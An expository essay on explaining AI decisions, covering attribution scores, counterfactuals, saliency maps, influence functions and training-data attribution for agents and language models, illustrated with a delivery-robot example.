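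The arithmetic is correct, but the scores measure shifts in an average, so a reader who takes them as a ranking of importance will draw the wrong conclusion. Létoffé and colleagues instead set v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the decision and to 0 otherwise, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average similarity ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises to 0.0 for a network that classified handwritten digits. But the corrected scores are still identity explanations. For both robots, guaranteeing L requires fixing both inputs, so each input again scores 1/2.

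### Limits of attribution scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with the two robots is general. The theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, and which give each input the score it would get on its own if the inputs don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

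An output might rise, fall or respond in some other way to small changes in one input. For any two such responses, a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model that responds each way, and the input gets the same score in both. Someone who has only the score can do no better than guess which model they have. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output would stay the same.

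The theorem is about the worst case, so ordinary trained networks might have been easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of their datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the case could do better on tabular data, but on images they were no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to find out.

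Correlated inputs also make it harder to tell which inputs mattered. If the robot measured noise as well as people, the two would rise and fall together, and two equally accurate models could rely on them to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlation no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its experiments, the order of two inputs with equal effects flipped nearly half the time. Switching to SHAP's "interventional" mode didn't help, although the software only approximates the causal method it is meant to implement.

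### Rules and counterfactuals

One can read a rule from a decision tree by following a case's path from the top to a decision and joining the test results along the way with "and". Any test that a stricter one makes redundant can be left out. If the robot's tree tests people first, today's path gives "at least 6 people and at least 30% battery, so L". This is a use explanation because it contains the boundaries. A trip with 2 people gives only "fewer than 6 people, so S", which doesn't show that the battery can matter in other cases.

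Researchers can also extract rules from a neural network. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes decompositional methods, which derive rules for individual neurons and merge them, from pedagogical methods, which infer rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. Both can describe decision boundaries, but Gilpin and colleagues warn that the extracted rules, like other surrogates, may not be faithful to the network.

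Counterfactual explanations describe boundaries without setting out a whole rule. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines them as statements of how the world would have to be different for the system to return another result, ideally with as little change as possible. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) gives the original search procedure as a minimisation, here with ℓ for the loss:

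$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\;\big[\,\ell(h(c), y) + d(x, c)\,\big]$$

The actual case is x, the model is h, the alternative decision is y, and the candidate case is c. The term ℓ is large if the model does not return y for c, and d is the distance between c and x. The search therefore favours a case close to x for which the model returns y.

For today's trip, the alternative decision is S. If only the number of people is reduced, the original robot still takes L with 7 or 6 people and switches to S at 5. If only the battery changes, it switches at 29%. The stricter robot switches at 7 people or at 59% battery. These counterfactuals distinguish two robots whose Shapley values were identical, and they can be found without access to either robot's rule. Three trial runs are enough to find the original robot's switch at 5 people. If an empty battery is known to give S and the decision switches only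 once between empty and today's charge, repeatedly halving that range finds the switch at 29% in six more runs.

The "smallest change" is hard to define when a counterfactual can change different kinds of input. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different inputs rarely have comparable scales. Suppose one counterfactual removes 3 people and another drains the battery by 41 percentage points. In raw units, removing 3 people is the smaller change. But if the number of people typically varies by 1 from trip to trip and the battery by 20 points, the battery change is smaller, at about 2 typical steps against 3. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests that several counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one, and that the right way to measure distance depends on the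 case.

Even several counterfactuals describe only parts of the boundary. A third robot might follow the original rule except that it requires 50% battery when there are 6 or 7 people. Today's two counterfactuals, at 5 people and at 29% battery, would be the same for both robots. With 6 people and 35% battery, however, the original takes L and the third takes S. Someone who needs to know what a robot does in that case needs the rule or more samples.

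### Saliency maps

When the input is an image, attribution usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that influenced the output. Gilpin and colleagues describe two ways to make one. In the occlusion method, researchers cover one part of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. If they can inspect the network's parameters, they can use a faster method and compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes.

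A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as maps should if they reflect what the network has learned. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which requires no trained model. Maps from Integrated Gradients fell in between: the signs of the scores changed, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible.

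A second test compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted plausible parts of the image even for the shuffled-label networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how far such results generalise, showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks built to control for this. The test is still used as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new method for image classification.

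Passing the test does not show how an agent uses what the map highlights. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel through it. Maps of a trained agent highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should have moved the highlight with it. Instead, the highlight's strength varied with the tunnel's position, and mirroring the whole scene did not restore the pattern.

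In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as much as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, to differing degrees, while the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not how. The highlighting of enemies had no substantial relationship with their distance from the player, although it had seemed to increase as they came closer.

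Researchers had rarely checked their interpretations of saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on these maps, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then changing the game to test those hypotheses.

### Whether attributions help people predict an agent

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an almost pure identity explanation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch but didn't show which shape meant which class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

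With fully correct heatmaps, participants predicted 69% of the answers on average, against 50% for guessing. Of these 51 participants, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule correctly. Some people had evidently worked out how the AI used the inputs from seeing which ones mattered and from the feedback, and others never did. When Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps to cover only 70% of the correct stretch, average accuracy fell to 54%. At 55% coverage it was 53%, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor one is worse than none.

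In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
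| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

For every goal, the answer participants most often chose from the saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal may differ from those that matter to the network. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were right. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the maps because they explain a single action, not a goal. But a developer debugging an agent may well want to know its goal, and would have little warning that the map had misled them.

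People also make their own assumptions about how inputs combine. *CoAX* (2026) interviewed 20 undergraduates about a model that predicted quality from five attributes, including pH and sulphates. The students commonly estimated how strongly each attribute favoured one answer or the other, then added up these estimates in their heads. This works if the model also adds up its inputs. It fails for the parcel robot. With 30 people and 20% battery, the very large crowd seems to outweigh the low battery, but the robot takes S. An explanation that gives each input a score of 1/2 would encourage this mistake, while one that says "both conditions must hold" would prevent it.

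Explanations can help people predict what an agent will do. In a user study reported by *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, the odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times those in the comparison conditions, one of which gave no explanation. The researchers found no significant difference between the method's explanations and those by human experts. None of these experiments compares, for the same agent, explanations that only identify which inputs mattered with explanations that also describe how they were used, so they cannot show how much adding the boundaries would help.

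### When identity is enough

A list of inputs can be enough to tell whether the agent used something it shouldn't have. If the building's managers forbid the robot to consider the recipient's job title, an explanation that truthfully includes "job title" reveals a violation, whatever the robot did with it. Baseline Shapley suits this purpose because an input that the model ignores always scores 0, so a nonzero score for the title proves that it had an influence. Similarly, Sheh and Monteath consider saliency maps useful for detecting when someone has tricked an image recogniser by altering the picture or placing a misleading object in the scene. They think such an explanation may be all one can expect from a service that finds similar images or products, where nobody is trying to deceive it.

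However, a score of 0 does not show that the robot ignores the job title. Suppose it considers the title only when the battery is between 30% and 40%. The Shapley calculation for today's trip uses battery levels of 20% and 70%, so the title never makes a difference and scores 0. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise the same inference in a study of clinical trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. The managers could check more directly by changing the job title, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the route changes. They would have to repeat this test across the full range of battery levels, or read the robot's rule.

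## Can the agent explain how its training led to the decision?

An engineer who has read the parcel robot's rule knows what the robot will do at any crowd size and battery level. The rule doesn't show why one threshold is 6 people, or whether the robot had good grounds for learning that number. A model explanation covers both by tracing the rule to the training data or background knowledge that produced it.

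Sheh and Monteath argue for explanations that trace a decision back to training, using the example of an autonomous military agent that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An attribute explanation might be a saliency map that highlights the shell. The people in charge would also want to know what in the training made a shell look like part of a weapon. If most rifles in the training photographs had patterned wooden stocks, for example, the agent might make the same mistake with a carved chair, and adding photographs of other rifles might help to correct it. People could not work out either of these things from the saliency map alone.

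The turtle comes from a 2017 experiment in which Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern they had designed to make a trained image classifier report a rifle. This case is harder to explain than it first appears because the pattern exploited the trained network as a whole, so there may be no particular photographs that caused the error. A model explanation might have to describe how the entire training process left the network open to such patterns.

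### Fred's trip

The same rule can arise in different ways. So far, both of the robot's thresholds have come from trip records. Suppose instead that people taught the robot by steering it on six trips, taking S with 2, 3 and 5 people in the corridor and L with 7, 13 and 14. The learner puts its threshold at 6, midway between the largest crowd on an S trip (5) and the smallest crowd on an L trip (7). An engineer wrote in the battery condition by hand. This robot behaves exactly like the earlier one and has the same attribute explanations, but its model explanations differ.

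Fred steered on the trip with 7 people. To find out whether that demonstration affected the robot's decision today, when there were 8 people, the developers can remove it from the training data, retrain the robot and see whether the decision changes. They can repeat this leave-one-out test for each demonstration.

| Demonstration left out | People threshold | Route today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | L |
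| 2 people, S | 6 | L |
| 3 people, S | 6 | L |
| 5 people, S | 5 | L |
| 7 people, L (Fred) | 9 | S |
| 13 people, L | 6 | L |
| 14 people, L | 6 | L |

Only Fred's trip changes today's route. The test also shows that the robot's other decisions depend on Fred's trip when there are 6, 7 or 8 people and enough battery. If Fred took the long way only to drop off a form, the robot has been making needless detours around crowds of those sizes. It would have made its detours around larger crowds even without Fred's trip. The developers could delete the trip or record more demonstrations with 6 to 12 people, since Fred's is the only one they have in that range.

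None of the six tests changes the battery threshold, because no demonstration produced it. The engineer chose 30% because the longer route sometimes drained a battery that started below that level. That reason is background knowledge, and it is useful when circumstances change. For example, if the company fits a larger battery, anyone who knows the reason can see that 30% may be too cautious.

Sheh and Monteath's example of an explanation with model depth and a post-hoc source is "Because Fred told me to go that way last week". Producing it doesn't require a leave-one-out test. A separate module could have found Fred's trip by searching the records for the trip most like today's. With 8 people in the corridor, the closest demonstration is Fred's, so the explanation happens to be right. With 12 people, the closest is the 13-person trip, and the module would output that trip with no indication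 that the answer is less reliable. The explanation would be wrong, because leaving out the 13-person trip doesn't change the decision.

As it sets the threshold, the learner could store the two demonstrations that determine it, so that it can later give an introspective answer. Sheh and Monteath note that developers can keep such information while training a decision tree, or infer it afterwards. They think attribute explanations are usually enough for a service robot, except when it learns as it works, because its user may then need to know what it has learned and from whom.

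### MYCIN and XPLAIN

Builders of expert systems faced the problem of missing background knowledge decades earlier. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) traces it to MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that advised on treating infections. A doctor could ask WHY the program was asking for a piece of information, or HOW it had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN would display the rules it had used. These introspective explanations described how the program used its inputs.

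One of MYCIN's rules excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven. The rule did not include the reason, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. Only a doctor who knows this can judge whether discoloured teeth matter when a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work. When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students, he discovered that the program lacked the reasons behind its conclusions, which the experts who supplied the rules had known.

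William Swartout's XPLAIN, which he described in 1981 and 1983, kept those reasons by generating the expert system from them. A developer first entered facts and causal relationships about the subject, along with general methods for achieving goals. XPLAIN then broke the program's overall goal into smaller goals until it reached steps a computer could carry out, and it recorded the process. If a developer had built the tetracycline rule this way, a doctor could have followed the record from the rule back to the fact about teeth and the general aim of avoiding side effects.

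Another system, Wick and Slagle's Joe (1989), recorded who had entered each piece of data and when. Such a record is enough for a robot to report that Fred told it something last week. XPLAIN's record is more informative because it also connects a piece of knowledge to the steps derived from it, but people had to write all the knowledge down. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in response to examples, which leaves no comparable chain of reasons. Researchers who want to know why a network learned something therefore usually try to identify the examples responsible.

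### Influence functions

A full leave-one-out test requires a separate training run for each example, which is impractical for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, t) = -\,u^{\top} H^{-1} v$$

Here z is a training example and t is the case to explain. The loss measures the model's error on an example. The gradient v shows how the loss on z changes with each of the trained model's parameters, and so which way training on z moves them. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction, and its inverse converts v into an estimated shift of the parameters. The gradient u, the same quantity for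 t, converts that shift into a change in the loss on t.

The result, 𝓘, is the effect on the test loss of giving z slightly more weight. Removing z from the n training examples reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in loss is −𝓘/n. If this change is positive, the model would do worse on the test case without z.

A simple average shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the robot estimates the time needed for the corridor by averaging six recorded trips, five of 48 seconds and one of 120, which gives 60 seconds. The loss is ½(θ − z)², where θ is the estimate and z is a recorded time. The slow trip's gradient is 60 − 120 = −60, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient u is also 1, because we are explaining the estimate itself. The predicted effect of removing the slow trip is −60/6, or −10 seconds. The true effect is −12 seconds, since the remaining trips average 48. With 1,000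 records, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small.

The approximation fails for Fred's trip. Giving the trip slightly less weight leaves the threshold at 6, the midpoint between 5 and 7, so its influence is 0. But removing the trip moves the threshold to 9. Influence functions need a learner that responds smoothly to small changes in weight, and the robot's learner responds only when a demonstration is removed.

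Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, and that training has reached the bottom. With n training examples and p parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, so they approximated the result by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without constructing the whole matrix. To check the estimates, they trained a simple classifier on images of handwritten digits and picked a test image it got wrong. They then removed the 500 training images with the highest estimated influence one at a time, retraining each time. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

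The Hessian proved important in a task of telling 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the model less confident in recognising a test image of a 7, because the model treated them as so unlike it. With the Hessian left out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help. A search for similar training examples would also miss the harmful ones.

Large neural networks violate the assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and that the loss often curves downwards in some directions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual mathematical fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates. Even the leave-one-out result varies with the randomness of training. To average out this variation when testing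 its method on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds. Each seed had one run on the full training data and 50 runs that each left out one example, so measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 runs.

Examples can also matter jointly. If a second colleague had taken L with 7 people, removing either that trip or Fred's would leave the threshold at 6, but removing both would raise it to 9. Each trip would score 0, although together they decided today's route. Standard influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up individual effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

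*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids much of the approximation by differentiating through every step of training. The method predicts almost exactly how a model's outputs change when developers remove training data. It still extrapolates from tiny changes in the weight given to training examples, so it requires smooth training. It also explains only one run, with a fixed starting point and data order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that whether such attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. Developers who want reliable explanations may therefore have to plan for them before training.

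### Tracing an agent's actions to its experience

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties gradually shape their behaviour. A single step rarely explains much, so *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) attributes decisions to groups of trajectories, which are sequences of observations, actions and rewards from earlier runs. The agents studied learn only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

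They first used a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, then grouped similar trajectories into clusters. For each cluster, they trained a new agent on the dataset without it. To explain a decision, they found the new agent whose action in the same situation differed most from the original agent's and attributed the decision to the cluster missing from its dataset. If several agents tied, they chose the one whose dataset had changed least, which they measured by comparing lists of numbers representing the full and reduced datasets.

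In a small grid with a goal and patches of lava, the researchers divided 60 trajectories into 10 clusters. Only three clusters received any attributions, and one of them received half of all attributions. The results for Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, are harder to interpret. A new agent trained without one of the 8 clusters disagreed with the original in 90% to 94% of situations, whichever cluster was missing. One cannot tell how much of this disagreement was due to the missing experience without knowing how often two agents trained on the full data would disagree. The two clusters that received the most attributions were also the two whose removal slightly raised the agent's expected score.

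In a study, 10 people who knew the grid well picked the attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. They found partial support for the claims about how trajectories influence agents, but could not support the claim that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories.

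If an agent is simple enough, researchers can compute the exact effect of removing an experience from its training. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest value. They logged every update to the table, so they could replay the log without selected updates. With all updates included, the car completed a route with junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they left out all the updates involving hazards, such as collisions or leaving the road, from the last part of training, it completed the route from none of them.

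The researchers then examined 47 decisions that the full agent would have made differently from an agent that was about to fail. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or only their penalties, made the full agent choose the failing agent's action. The median group contained one experience. For example, the car braked and steered left at a junction because in training episode 435 it had accelerated straight ahead there and left the road. Without that experience, it would have accelerated straight ahead again. When the experience stayed in the log without its penalty, the car still chose to brake, but by a much smaller margin.

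This is about as precise as a model explanation can be, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action changed 6 of the 26 decisions the researchers could check this way. Replaying a log also assumes the agent would have had the same later experiences.

That assumption fails for agents that learn from their own actions. Suppose the parcel robot kept learning after Fred's demonstration, took L on trips with 6, 7 and 8 people, and added those trips to its data. Deleting only Fred's trip would then leave today's route unchanged, because the robot's own trips would keep the threshold between 5 and 6. But if the robot had never had Fred's trip, it would have taken S on all three of those trips and would take S today. Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that replaying recorded data cannot in general reveal what would have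 happened if the agent had collected new data. Replaying old data and collecting new data can even give opposite answers about whether an experience helped or harmed the agent.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, kept the problem manageable by considering one round of training at a time. They scored each recent experience by whether it pushed the agent's parameters towards a chosen action. They used these scores to trace how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential experiences were ones in which slowing had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential ones also involved following another car. Discarding the experiences that scored as harmful let agents match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across several tasks. The scores are evidently useful,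 but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened without a given experience.

An experience that looks harmful in one round of training can prove beneficial later. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found such cases in a lunar-landing simulation and developed a method that follows effects across rounds. They tested it on two simulated walking robots by removing groups of experiences and retraining for two rounds. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an earlier method that ignores later training. Some of the error may come from chance, because each retrained agent gathered new experience. Still, with correlations this low, the method provides only weak evidence that a particular experience caused a particular decision.

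In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a small language model to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by rewarding some early responses that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier set-up, removing the rewarded responses and retraining had weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of random ones had no effect, so there was a cause for attribution to find.

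Attribution methods at first seemed to work, picking out the rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance. But ranking training steps by how much they changed the model, without considering the behaviour, worked about as well. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything, and among those steps they did no better than random selection. When Nautiyal scored individual responses, the results changed from run to run, and even between two sets of responses from the same trained model. The results were more promising when Nautiyal examined only the tokens that made up "QZXBT", so part of the problem may be that whole responses are too coarse a unit.

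### Tracing text to training documents

Searching the training data for text that matches the model's output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this across trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The system finds long passages that the output shares word for word with training documents and ranks the documents by relevance. A match proves that the model was trained on the passage, but the model might have written the same output without it, especially if the same words occur in thousands of other documents.

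Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source highly. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that appear in many programs.

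Influence functions can in principle find sources that share no wording with the output, but researchers have rarely checked whether those sources taught the model what it needed. Sindlinger and colleagues did so by training pairs of language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair received all the data, and the other received the same data without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun or stating a particular fact. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", the removed sentences had probably taught it the difference. They then tested whether three attribution methods ranked those sentences highly. On average, the methods found relevant sentences, but these did not always have the chosen property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

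Earlier results on facts were mixed as well. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in one study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another, keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated the fact. The influence scores may still have been right, since a model can learn from indirect evidence. When Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text, the model still learned the construction from related ones, so no document containing the construction could have explained how it did so.

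### Are model explanations still neglected?

Sheh and Monteath wrote in 2018 that researchers in explainable AI had largely forgotten model explanations. This was a reasonable description of the field at the time, with at least one important exception. Koh and Liang had published their work on influence functions in 2017, with the stated aim of explaining where a model came from, and Sheh and Monteath did not cite it. But Koh and Liang themselves observed that machine-learning researchers had made little use of influence functions. As late as 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to explain reinforcement learning by attributing decisions to training data.

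That is no longer true of training data. By April 2026, Rege had sorted the work on attribution for agents and similar learners into eight families. They differ in what they remove from training, what they assume about later data and which outcome they measure. Researchers have since added exact replay for simple agents and tests with planted behaviours.

Most of these methods produce a ranked list of examples, the model-depth counterpart of a list of the inputs that mattered. An engineer could learn from such a list that Fred's trip was important, but not that the learner had placed its threshold midway between that trip and the one with 5 people. The methods also explain little about background knowledge, such as rules that engineers write by hand or the rewards they choose. Irfan and colleagues come closest, because they separate the effect of an accident from that of the penalty designers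 attached to it.

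## Is the explanation about one decision or about how the agent behaves in general?

Someone waiting for a parcel wants to know why a delivery robot took the long route today, while a building manager wants to know which routes it will take next week. Answers to both questions can use the same rule and training records, so the requests differ in scope rather than in source or depth. Sheh and Monteath distinguish justification from teaching by intent, and for them an explanation is a justification only if it is meant to account for a specific decision or group of decisions.

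Some teaching explanations stay close to individual cases. A user can ask which other cases the system considers similar, and the system can answer with past cases or invented ones. For the parcel robot, one answer might be last Tuesday's trip, with 9 people in the corridor and 65% battery. Other teaching explanations describe decision boundaries, and Sheh and Monteath warn that these explanations could be very complex if the boundary is. The most abstract requests are about whole classes of decisions, such as which attributes matter for a class or how two classes differ. One answer might be that the robot takes L when the corridor is crowded and it has charge to spare, and S otherwise.

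### Local and global explanations

Researchers more often divide explanations into local and global ones, according to how much of the agent's behaviour they cover, and some also call this division scope. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses "local" for explanations that analyse a specific decision and "global" for those that describe an agent's general strategy. Sheh and Monteath define scope by what the explanation is for. They discuss coverage under source, where they note that a post-hoc rationalisation may hold only near one decision or may be meant to hold everywhere.

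Local explanations usually justify a decision, and global ones usually teach how the agent behaves, but there are exceptions. Suppose the robot's operator answers a complaint about today's trip by reciting the whole rule. The explanation is global because it covers every possible trip, but it is a justification because its purpose is to account for one. If the operator instead shows a new colleague a single trip as an example of how the robot behaves, the explanation is local but its purpose is to teach.

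It is hard to tell an explanation's intent from its wording alone. From "With 5 people it would have taken the corridor", the person with the late parcel learns why today's crowd mattered, and the manager learns where the limit is. Sheh and Monteath list the questions that prompt such answers under teaching, but people also ask them about one decision they want to overturn. The phrase "group of decisions" adds to the difficulty. The same sentence could be a justification if it accounts for all this month's detours, or a teaching explanation if it accounts for detours in general.

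This matters little when someone is writing requirements, because they can state what the explanation is for. Testing a finished system requires an observable measure, and the obvious one is whether people can predict decisions that the explanation didn't mention. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes prediction tasks combined with interviews as a promising way to study how people understand an AI system.

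Two study designs from 2026 use prediction in this way. Qian and colleagues give participants a readable version of an agent's policy and ask which action the agent will take in selected Atari situations. Participants rate their trust in the agent in a separate task, so that an increase in trust isn't mistaken for an increase in understanding. *CausalXRL* (2026) asks people to predict an agent's next plan in a strategy game. One group can look back at earlier positions, while the other instead sees a diagram of the local causes of the agent's behaviour. The diagrams are local explanations, but the task tests whether people learn enough from them to predict the agent's next plan.

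### Three cases that teach the robot's rule

Suppose a new colleague knows that the robot takes L when the number of people and the battery percentage both reach certain whole-number minimums, but doesn't know what those minimums are. A minimum of 0 would mean that the attribute has no effect.

A justification of today's trip could be "there were enough people and enough battery". This is true and may satisfy the person waiting for the parcel. But if the colleague knows only that the robot took L with 8 people and 70% battery, they can work out only that the people minimum is between 0 and 8 and the battery minimum is between 0% and 70%. That leaves 9 × 71 = 639 possible rules, whereas three better-chosen cases would leave only one.

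| What the colleague has seen | People minimum | Battery minimum | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's trip only: 8 people, 70%, L | 0 to 8 | 0% to 70% | 639 |
| Instead: 6 people, 30%, L | 0 to 6 | 0% to 30% | 217 |
| Also: 5 people, 30%, S | 6 | 0% to 30% | 31 |
| Also: 6 people, 29%, S | 6 | 30% | 1 |

The detour with 6 people and 30% battery shows that the minimums are at most 6 people and 30%. When the robot takes S with 5 people and 30%, the battery can't be the reason, because 30% was enough for the detour, so the people minimum must be 6. The same reasoning applied to 6 people and 29% puts the battery minimum at 30%.

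The colleague needs all three cases to identify both minimums. Without the second, the people minimum could be anything from 0 to 6, and without the third, the battery minimum could be anything from 0% to 30%. Without the first, the robot might need 20 people and 90% battery, or might never take L at all. No other pair of cases would be enough either, because the colleague needs one S trip to rule out a people minimum of 5, a different S trip to rule out a battery minimum of 29%, and an L trip to rule out higher minimums.

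A justification that quotes the thresholds, such as "8 is at least 6 and 70% is at least 30%", also teaches the reader the whole rule, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The three cases are enough to identify the rule only because the colleague already knows its form. Someone who assumes that the robot adds up its inputs might conclude that it takes L whenever ten times the number of people plus the battery percentage is at least 90. The three cases score 90, 80 and 89, so this rule fits them all, but it predicts the wrong route when the crowd is large and the battery is low.

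Two of the three cases show the robot not making a detour. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes a review by MIT and Harvard researchers of 35 papers on human-robot teaching. The researchers argue that people need to see a robot in varied environments and to see negative examples, which lead author Serena Booth says are very rare in the field. They based these recommendations on theories of how people learn concepts and had not yet tested them on robots.

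### Machine teaching

Choosing examples so that a particular learner arrives at the right model is called machine teaching. For agents trained on rewards, researchers often assume that the learner watches what the agent does, infers what it values and then works out what it would do elsewhere. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, explains how each demonstration narrows the possibilities:

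$$w^{\top}(\mu^{*}-\mu)\ge 0$$

The list w holds the reward or penalty for each feature, such as a step or a patch of mud. The lists μ* and μ count how often each feature occurs on the robot's path and on an alternative path. The inequality means the robot's path must be at least as good as the alternative. Suppose a robot taxi takes 6 steps to avoid mud when it could have taken 4 steps and crossed one muddy square. If the penalty is 1 for a step and m for mud, then −6 must be at least −4 − m, so m is at least 2. A demonstration in which the taxi drives through mud would set an upper limit on m, much as the L and S trips limit the parcel robot's thresholds from both sides.

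Narayan taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots through demonstrations, tests and feedback. One group only predicted the robot's path in each test. A second group also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Neither method produced a significant gain, either immediately or among the 30 people who returned a day or so later. Narayan suggests in the thesis that both methods improved retention, but the differences between the groups' changes over time could easily have arisen by chance.

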